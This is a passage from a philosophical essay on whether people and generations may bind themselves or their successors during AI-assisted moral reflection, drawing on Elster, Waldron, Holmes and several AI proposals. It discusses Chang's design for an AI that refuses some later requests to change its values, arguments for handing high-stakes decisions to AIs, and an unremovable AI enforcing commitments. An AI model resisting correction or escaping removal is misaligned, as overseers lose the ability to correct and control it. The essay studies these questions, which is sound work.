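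Miller and colleagues suggest that the AI should agree to the first change only if it also binds itself to reject any later change that is worse by its original goal. By that goal, a war that leaves 50 paperclips is better than an outcome with none, so the AI would reject the second change. If the AI does this every time, each of its past goals remains grounds for a veto. This resembles the unanimous rule of Carroll and colleagues, except that only values the AI has held count.

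This is sensible for an AI that changes its goals to strike bargains, the case Miller and colleagues have in mind. It is much less attractive for someone who may have been wrong from the start. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that a deeply racist person with such a veto would never accept a less racist version of himself.

The same commenter proposed allowing only two or three steps between a person and the extrapolated self that the AI consults, but letting that self raise or lower the number later. A fixed limit would be binding, though arbitrary. If the extrapolated self can change the limit, a self two steps away could allow four, just as Gandhi at 95 per cent would allow 90.

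### Waiting before acting

Rules about timing do not require anyone to decide whose values should win. Ruth might bind her later self temporarily by promising not to do anything irreversible until six months after she reaches a conclusion, and to spend those months away from the AI.

Let p be the chance that her conclusion is right, B what waiting costs if it is, L the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and d the chance that waiting would expose the mistake. Waiting is worthwhile when

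(1 − p) × d × L > p × B.

Suppose p is 0.5 and d is 0.3. If wrongly selling the house would mean a loss of 100 for Ruth and a delay would mean a loss of 5, she should wait, because 15 is more than 2.5. If she has concluded that she should stop buying eggs from caged hens, a mistake might mean a loss of only 1 for her. If the loss from delay is still 5, she should stop buying them now, because 0.15 is less than 2.5.

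The value of waiting depends mainly on d, which will be close to zero if the conversations have permanently changed Ruth's values. B also often falls on someone else. If the eighteenth-century planter waits six months to make sure he really opposes slavery, the people he enslaves remain enslaved for those six months.

### AI may suggest but not justify

Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, proposes a procedure for groups that want AI help with ethical decisions. First, the group uses software to map existing writing on the problem. A few experts then state the moral principle that should guide the answer, such as precaution, and ask a language model to draft ways of applying it as explicit, step-by-step rules. A committee of different people, working without the AI, accepts, amends or rejects the drafts. It must record its reasons and any dissent, and defend its choice with an argument that stands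 on its own. The group then applies the chosen rule, perhaps as a pilot at first, and must revise or revoke it if the results differ from the expectations that justified it.

This is based on the idea that AI may suggest moral conclusions but not justify them. Rivelli adapts it from the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, who distinguished how scientists discover an idea from how they justify it. A chemist may get a theory from a dream, but the dream is no reason for other chemists to believe it. Rivelli argues that an AI cannot learn from data alone which moral framework to choose, so people have to supply the moral premises and take responsibility for them.

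The rule stops the people who make the decision from accepting a conclusion merely because an impressive system produced it. But Rivelli's argument shows only that an AI needs premises from people, not that its reasoning from those premises should count for nothing. We often give weight to a doctor's advice without being able to check each step. If the committee can follow the AI's argument, the rule restricts little, because the committee can adopt the argument as its own. But the rule in effect bans the committee from accepting conclusions at Yudkowsky's long distance.

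Rivelli's committee is more independent than Ruth's brother, since its members did not take part in the conversation with the AI and need not be close to anyone who did. But they see only the options they are given. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues tested steered people through what it brought up and what it left out, and even a careful reading of a draft may not reveal what is missing. The committee must also check that each draft is faithful to the principle the experts chose at the start. That makes sense for a regulator applying the precautionary principle to a new technology, but in moral reflection it limits change, because a draft showing that the principle was wrong would fail the check.

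Another of Carlsmith's readers imagined a reviewer with even less exposure. Many simulated copies of a person pursue a risky line of thought in a locked room. A supervising copy stays outside and may read their conclusion only if all of them pass a lie-detector test in which they say that they came across no dangerous idea. The test would catch copies who know that something went wrong, but not copies who had read Carlsmith's novel, because they would sincerely say that they had learned something.

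A trial has a related limit. Ruth could give away a tenth of her income for a year before committing to a third, and decide beforehand that debt or growing resentment would count as failure. She could then judge the trial partly by standards she already had. But she would mostly learn whether she can live with the conclusion, not whether it is true. A year of giving, among people who also give, could also change her values further. Some decisions, such as having a child, do not allow a trial.

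### Values that stay protected

In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) proposes a layer of control above an AI's ordinary goal-seeking. It would check whether a goal takes account of long-term effects, everyone affected and irreversible losses. If the checks conflict, the AI can change the goal, refuse, ask for human review or take a reversible holding action. People can revise the rules of this layer, but some values must be safe from what Chang calls "foreseeable capture". The model is Ulysses, who could predict that the Sirens' song would take over his judgement. Chang concludes that an AI should not honour every later request to change its values, because the person or institution making the request may be under that kind of influence.

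This is narrower than a veto for the original self, since it protects values only against influences that people can identify in advance. In January, Ruth might list warning signs, such as the AI discouraging her from seeing old friends, telling her things that prove false, or leaving her unable to explain why anyone would disagree with it. If these signs appeared, her brother would have a reason to hold her to her promise about her children, whereas a change of mind without them would deserve more respect. Her list would serve roughly the same purpose as P's list of symptoms, although P compiled his from experience.

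People can also abuse such a list. The planter might write that listening to agitators is a sign of capture. Chang discusses a similar problem, in which an employee exposes fraud although the company's rules forbid it. If wrongdoers control the institution, its formal approval does not make a decision legitimate. Chang therefore asks whether a decision has proper authorisation, whether those in charge are really accountable, and whether there are signs of capture. He admits that these questions are hard to answer in an institution that may already be captured, and that his test does not settle every case. He gives no formulas for measuring these criteria and has not tested the design, so its main use for now is to show what a good limit would have to distinguish.

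### The case for handing over

All these rules assume that people should keep some control over what comes of the reflection. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. The argument is that future AIs could be more virtuous and more intelligent than people, could decide fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change, and should keep revising their values in response to arguments. Bentham's Bulldog considers it very frightening to lock in anything close to our current values, and asks us to imagine any past society doing the same.

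The argument depends heavily on how bad a moral mistake could be. Some philosophers think the best population is the one with the greatest total welfare. Others think an extra happy life makes the world better only if its happiness passes some threshold. If the first group filled space with vast numbers of barely happy beings, the second might consider the result actively bad. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future based on a reasonable compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that a future with no moral guidance would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise.

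If we take both figures as exactly a tenth, the best future is worth 100, the compromise 10 and the unguided future 1. Suppose handing over leads to the compromise unless it fails, which it does with probability r. If a failure is worth 0, handing over is better than the unguided future when 10 × (1 − r) > 1, so any risk below 90 per cent is acceptable. If a failure is as bad as the best future is good, at −100, the condition becomes 10 × (1 − r) − 100r > 1, and the risk has to be below about 8 per cent. So the case for handing over depends at least as much on how bad a failure would be as on how much a success would gain.

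Bentham's Bulldog proposes handing over to AIs only later, once there is strong evidence that they are not scheming, have stable preferences, are good at philosophy and are willing to change their values for good reasons. The AIs should also have made good decisions when little was at stake, for instance in running a company, and people should have consulted them on high-stakes decisions for a time. Waiting periods and trials fit this plan, but a permanent veto for present values would block the moral progress that is the reason for handing over.

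We might instead keep the final decision and treat the AI as an adviser. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to ignore advice they dislike, and thinks most would not care much if a superintelligent AI told them that wild animal suffering was a serious problem. Handing the decision to the AI is therefore a commitment to accept the outcome, and it matters most when people would object. Bentham's Bulldog justifies this commitment on the grounds that their objections are unreliable.

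This makes the test of philosophical ability crucial. Bentham's Bulldog suggests designing benchmarks and surveying professional philosophers on whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. Philosophers can judge arguments they can follow, but they would be much less help with conclusions that no human understands. Running a company well shows competence more than moral insight.

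Bentham's Bulldog also argues that limits cannot preserve our values for long without a frightening degree of lock-in. On this view, our values will drift anyway if nobody locks them in, so the possibility that AIs might change them is no special objection to handing over. But a limit can fall between lock-in and unchecked drift if it expires, or if it rules out one act and leaves people free to change their minds about everything else.

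The essay includes a compromise of this kind, in which humans would keep control of the solar system and a large share of resources, and AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people care mainly about what happens near them, so both sides might get most of what they want. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that people might still be horrified by what the AIs did with the rest. Ruth could make a similar bargain by protecting her relationship with her children and leaving everything else open. The bargain would be hard to keep if she concluded that the money she spends on them should go to strangers.

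## May a group or a generation bind others to a reflection process?

Ruth's promises bind only herself, but if the citizens vote to follow an AI's conclusions about animals, they also bind the neighbours who voted against doing so, and perhaps grandchildren who never had a vote. Political theorists have long argued about the same problem in constitutions, which many writers describe as a people's way of tying itself to the mast.

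Spinoza made an early comparison between kings and Ulysses, which Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound*. Wise kings, Spinoza says, tell their judges to ignore even a royal command that breaks established law, so judges who refuse such a command are still obeying the king. The comparison works because the same man gives both orders, as Ulysses did. When a people adopts a constitution, however, some of its members give the first order and others, often much later, give the second.

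### Elster's change of mind

In 1979 Elster suggested that periodic elections could be "the electorate's method of binding itself and of protecting itself against its own impulsiveness". *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell 2025) traces how Elster came to reject this idea. He already had doubts in 1979, when he noted that each generation wants to bind its successors while staying free of its predecessors. He concluded that later generations need not feel bound, and have no right to bind anyone in turn. By 2000 he called the suggestion about elections a mistake and wrote that obviously no electorate had ever bound itself in this way.

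One reason was that constitutions often restrain people other than their authors. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told Elster that in politics people never try to limit themselves, only others. Later, in *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, Elster (2009) asked whether legislatures that write constitutions bind themselves or bind others to gain more freedom of action for themselves. He also came to think that a society differs from a divided person, because part of a person can plan on behalf of the rest, but no group in a society has a comparable claim to speak for everyone.

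A society also has no equivalent of Ulysses's crew, because the judges and police who enforce a constitution belong to the society they are restraining. They may share its panic or stop enforcing the constitution. Elster acknowledged that bodies such as the International Monetary Fund stand outside a country, but they can only make it more expensive to break a commitment.

Rothwell thinks he gave up too much. In her view, people can have commitments they never chose, and a constitution can restrain a government without making any act impossible. A smoker who has told his friends he is quitting can still smoke, but he will hear sarcastic comments. Likewise, a government can still violate its constitution, but citizens and other countries will treat the violation as serious. This is a plausible account of how a constitution restrains people, but it does not show that earlier people had a right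 to impose the restraint. Rothwell herself considers constitutional precommitment undemocratic and thinks that is the point of it.

### Waldron: later citizens are not under a spell

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to the whole comparison. Kis (2009) sets out Waldron's case in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* before trying to answer it.

Suppose a founding majority protects free speech in a constitution that is hard to amend, and lets judges strike down laws that violate it. Fifty years later, most citizens want to restrict political advertising. The Ulysses model assumes that the founders were thinking clearly and that the later majority's judgment is impaired, like that of Ulysses when he hears the Sirens. Waldron sees no reason to believe this. The later citizens may have listened to both sides and thought about justice as carefully as the founders did. The founders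 disagreed among themselves too, and only the number of people holding each view has changed. A compulsory delay would give panics time to pass without taking the decision away from the majority.

Waldron's deeper reason, in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, concerns respect. He argues that we give people rights because we trust them to think responsibly about how their interests relate to other people's. The same trust supports letting them help make the laws, so a defender of rights cannot consistently portray ordinary voters as selfish predators. When people disagree about something that needs a common decision, each is entitled to take part on equal terms.

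Waldron notes that even Ronald Dworkin, who supports judicial review, accepted that a country would lose some self-government if experts could overrule laws merely because they thought them unjust. This would be so even if the experts improved every law they changed. The same would be true of an AI that was always right about ethics, though people might decide that its answers were worth the loss.

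Ulysses also gave his crew a definite instruction, whereas judges must decide what abstract phrases mean. Waldron notes that American courts struck down about 150 laws on labour relations and working conditions between 1885 and 1930. Supporters of the courts can point to the Supreme Court's ruling against school segregation. Waldron doubts that anyone can work out whether judicial review has done more good than harm, since we would need to know how the struggle against segregation would have gone without it. Whoever applied a charter for moral reflection would have similar latitude in interpreting phrases like "free from manipulation".

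A founding text can also divert debate from a moral question to the meaning of the text. Waldron thinks countries have discussed capital punishment more wisely when they could consider the risk of executing innocent people without first settling what an old document meant by "unusual". Humanity could similarly spend generations debating what the founders of a reflection process meant by "reflection".

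The objection has a limit because, as the philosopher David Estlund points out, Waldron asks legitimate authority to accommodate only reasonable disagreement, or disagreement in good faith. If an AI had flattered half the population into a new moral view, those people would be sincere, but the AI would have swayed them as the Sirens swayed sailors. The founders could have fallen for the same flattery, though, so their opponents' being flattered is not automatically a reason to side with the founders.

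### Holmes: some constraints create the power to decide

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a constitution ratified two centuries ago should bind people now, and why a minority should be able to block amendments. As Kis explains it, Holmes answers that individuals cannot decide anything together until they have a procedure for deciding, and will not get far if that procedure is always open to challenge. Holmes compares constitutions to the rules of grammar, which make it possible to say things. If a parliament could change the counting rule after each vote, its votes would settle nothing. Founders who make such changes difficult give later generations an ability to decide things together that they would otherwise lack.

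Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, uses this point against the Ulysses comparison. Ulysses was already the captain of an obedient crew when he gave his order, whereas a scattered population with no decision rule and no agreement about who belongs to it cannot give itself orders. It cannot even adopt majority rule by majority vote, since the vote would count only if the rule were already in place.

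Waldron replies that settling on a procedure is not precommitment, because whatever the procedure produces will be valid, whereas Ulysses ruled out one particular act. Kis thinks the difference is smaller. If one procedure tends to produce better decisions than another, people who adopt it rule out many bad decisions in advance, even if they could not name any of them. This makes sense even when nobody is frightened or under a spell. People who disagree about the right decisions can still check whether the participants in each procedure have the time, the information and a motive to listen to distant groups.

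Kis illustrates this with Condorcet's jury theorem. If three people vote independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. With 101 such people, the figure is about 98 per cent. But Kis points out that a voter in a huge electorate has little reason to become well informed, since one vote hardly ever decides the outcome. If systematic misinformation lowers each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority of 101 is right only about 2 per cent of the time. Kis uses this as part of a case for elected representatives over direct votes.

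Reflection with AI threatens the theorem's other assumption, that people make mistakes independently. If a million voters consult the same system, their votes may be little better evidence than a single vote. A reader commenting on *The Long (Self-)Correction* worries that a society which hands much of its thinking to AI will depend on a few very prolific systems with very uniform output. A procedure could therefore be reliable when its founders adopt it and unreliable thirty years later, so their successors need a way to change it.

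### Not knowing what one will come to value

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan tried to show why self-interested people would accept general rules. If people do not know whether they will end up rich or poor, they have reason to choose rules they could live with either way. But most people have a fair idea of where they will end up, and those who find that the rules make them worse off lose their reason to support those rules.

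A more recent version of the argument starts from uncertainty about values. Someone may know what job and income they will have in twenty years but not what they will care about. This uncertainty gives them a selfish reason to keep some options open, including a few they now dislike. The economist David Kreps described this as choosing a menu today and a dish tomorrow.

Let p be the chance that a person comes to prefer the option they now reject, γ what they lose if the rules have excluded it by then, and k the cost of keeping both options available. They should pay to keep both if

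p × γ > k.

Suppose a farmer wants the law to protect livestock farming for ever, and a vegan neighbour wants a permanent ban. The farmer sees a 20 per cent chance of adopting the neighbour's view and would then lose 50 units of value if the law could not change, an expected loss of 10. The neighbour sees a 10 per cent chance of moving the other way and would then lose 60, an expected loss of 6. If each would lose 5 by keeping the question open, both should prefer a law they can revise to a permanent one in their favour, and neither has to give up any present conviction to do so. But a neighbour who put the chance at 1 per cent would have an expected loss of only 0.6 and would still prefer the permanent ban.

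This reasoning favours time limits, review dates and clear ways to withdraw. In a dispute over housing, a town might allow building in stages, with permissions that lapse unless the council renews them. A finished block of flats is hard to undo, but the town can stop authorising new ones. The same reasoning applies to conclusions that nobody can yet imagine. People cannot meaningfully consent to those now, but they can consent to rules for trying, reviewing and dropping new ideas.

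The argument does not directly apply to people who are not yet born. The farmer keeps options open because he may want them himself, and he will never have his great-granddaughter's values. The argument also covers only those futures that people can connect with something they already value and could reach by a realistic route, such as learning. Later generations may care about things that nobody alive today would recognise, and prudence gives people today no reason to make sacrifices for those things. Older voters also have less reason to make sacrifices to keep options open, because their values are less likely to change. Many people care about their descendants or have projects that only successors can finish, but this protects the unborn only as far as someone alive happens to care. To protect the rest, we need a moral principle, such as that no generation may claim a power over its successors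 that it would deny to its predecessors.

### Who would have agreed?

Imagine the world's adults vote 70 to 30 to bind humanity to a reflection process with AI. Suppose also that everyone lives to exactly 80, the same number of babies are born each year, and support does not vary with age. After fifty years, only people aged 68 or over will have had a vote. They make up 15 per cent of the population, and about 10 per cent of the population voted yes. After 62 years nobody who voted is alive, yet some advocates expect the long reflection to take centuries at least.

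Thomas Jefferson thought that a constitution enforced beyond its natural life rested on force, not right. In a 1789 letter that Rothwell quotes, he wrote that the earth "belongs always to the living generation". Under a narrower principle in American law, one legislature may not bind its successors. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) reappraises that principle.

Defenders of inherited commitments sometimes answer that the people who made them and the people who inherit them belong to one community. Dworkin compares a citizen who voted against a decision to a player who shares in the team's defeat. This makes some sense for a country with common institutions. Humanity has no parliament or court that everyone recognises, so it looks more like Holmes's scattered population than like a team. Saying that dissenters would agree if they thought about it properly is no better.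 Dworkin himself objected to such arguments on the ground that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Here the argument is also circular, because it assumes what people would think on reflection, which the process is supposed to find out.

Doing nothing also binds people without their consent. The same commenter on Wei Dai's essay imagines someone who sincerely values happiness and sends out self-copying probes to fill the universe with it. In this scenario, the result turns out not to be what anyone wanted. A generation that allowed this would constrain its successors more than any constitution has. The lack of consent therefore counts against every option, and most strongly against those that later people cannot reverse.

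Whether a minority may leave depends on what it would do next. A religious community that refuses to discuss ethics with an AI can stay out without stopping anyone else from taking part. A group that wants to launch the probes would settle, for everyone, a question that the others are still considering. Stopping that group is closer to protecting the others' say in the decision than to imposing an outcome, although the organisers might be tempted to describe every refusal as a similar threat.

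How tightly the process binds later generations depends largely on the voting rule. If it takes three quarters of the votes to end the process, 26 per cent of voters can keep the other 74 per cent in it. If the process lapses every twenty years unless a majority renews it, each generation has a say, but one complacent generation could let it lapse. That may be less dangerous than it sounds, because people can restart a reflection that their parents abandoned but cannot recall the probes. It would therefore make sense to require a very large majority for irreversible acts and only an ordinary one for ending the discussion.

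### A crew that never retires

Elster found nothing outside society that could hold it to its commitments as the crew held Ulysses, but a sufficiently powerful AI might be able to. A constitution needs each new generation of judges, officials and police to keep upholding it, and they can reinterpret, neglect or abandon it. This makes good constitutions fragile, but it also lets people escape bad ones. An AI that controlled payments, communications and weapons, and did not need human help to keep running, could prevent that escape.

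If each generation has a 30 per cent chance of abandoning a harmful commitment, the commitment has about a 17 per cent chance of lasting five generations. If AI enforcement cuts each generation's chance of abandoning it to 1 per cent, its chance of lasting that long rises to about 95 per cent. A good commitment would last equally well, so the founders should want enforcement this strong only if they are very confident that they are right, or if being wrong would do little harm.

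These figures are invented, and no one knows how permanent such an arrangement would be. That would depend on whether people could switch the AI off, whether it needed them to run its power stations and chip factories, and who decided what the commitment required. If the AI also decided what the commitment required, it would have the latitude that worries Waldron in judges, without retirement or new appointments to limit it. Kis thinks a self-governing people can let others exercise judgement on its behalf, but only while it keeps them under adequate control. Adequate control of an AI would have to include the power to remove it. But if later people can remove the AI, they can also escape the commitment. The founders have to decide how much control to give up for a more binding commitment, because whatever makes the AI harder to remove also makes it more dangerous if it turns out to serve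 someone else.

Giving AI a more limited role would avoid some of these problems. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* suggests that very truthful AI systems could act as witnesses, so that parties to an agreement could trust each other without revealing their secrets. Such a system might report that a country was preparing to launch probes and leave people to decide what to do.

### Correcting the people who write the rules

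Wei Dai argues in *The Long (Self-)Correction* that people are not yet fit to oversee powerful AI, or to serve as the model for its values, because we have no workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and mostly do not realise this. Much of everyday morality is a contest for status that does not reward careful thought. Neither more time to think nor AI that sincerely helped us think would necessarily fix these flaws. Wei Dai wants humanity to correct them before it reshapes the universe, but expects this to take a long time and possibly fail.

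Wei Dai and Toby Ord may disagree about the order of events. Ord wanted humanity to be safe from catastrophe before the long reflection began, but Wei Dai thinks humanity cannot be safe until its flaws are largely corrected, because a flawed society might lock in a mistake early on. Ord sees the two proposals as parts of one process and is wary of formalising it, since that could make it easier to get stuck.

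If Wei Dai is right, the founders of a reflection process will have all these flaws when they write its rules, including overconfidence in those rules. That is a good reason to write few rules. But the people who later ask for release may be just as flawed, so we cannot simply defer to them. Like Ord, Wei Dai would let humanity's slow moral progress continue and give nobody the power to derail it permanently.

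The commenter quoted above suggests why this might work. What we call self-correction often comes from other people, who have different blind spots. If so, humanity has a reason to want many separate communities and AI systems, and to let groups leave the main process, even if it is confident in that process.

The proposal leaves open who would certify that the correction was complete, and whoever did so would have a great deal of power. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* suggests a gradual route in which developers start with AI that helps many people negotiate, understand complex information and coordinate. People might later hand control to a single system, but only once they had become good at governing themselves reflectively. Even if nobody can get all eight billion people to agree, a solution coordinated among 100,000 would be better than one coordinated among 100. The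 order matters because people who hand over control first may be unable to use anything they learn afterwards.

### A fixed outcome or an open procedure

Suppose the citizens are choosing between two laws. Under the outcome law, whatever the AI concludes about animals takes effect permanently. Under the inquiry law, people examine the question with several AI systems every twenty years and then vote. Any later majority can change the inquiry after a two-year delay.

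The outcome law overrides later citizens who disagree in good faith. Holmes's defence of constraints does not justify it, because the citizens could make decisions together without it. The inquiry law does give them a way to decide, and its delay is the safeguard that Waldron himself recommends against panic. It also imposes less on people who never consented, since they can change it, though they will still have grown up with the institutions and habits it produced.

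However, a majority might use an open procedure to abolish all future inquiries or take the vote away from vegetarians, so the citizens have a reason to make a few things harder to change than the rest. Waldron accepts that democracy depends on the right to take part, and that majority decisions have moral authority only under conditions such as free speech and free association. These rights are the best candidates for extra protection because they protect later people's ability to disagree with the founders. Waldron would still object if a court had the last word on what the rights meant, and presumably also if an AI did.

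Even these protections favor some views over others. Someone who is certain that scripture has settled the question gains nothing from keeping it open, and the argument from uncertainty gives them no reason to join. The rules about who takes part also partly determine the outcome in advance. Pigs have no vote in an inquiry about how to treat them, and neither do the people who will live with its results in two hundred years. Today's voters could reopen the question every twenty years, follow the procedure perfectly, and still never give any weight to either group's interests.
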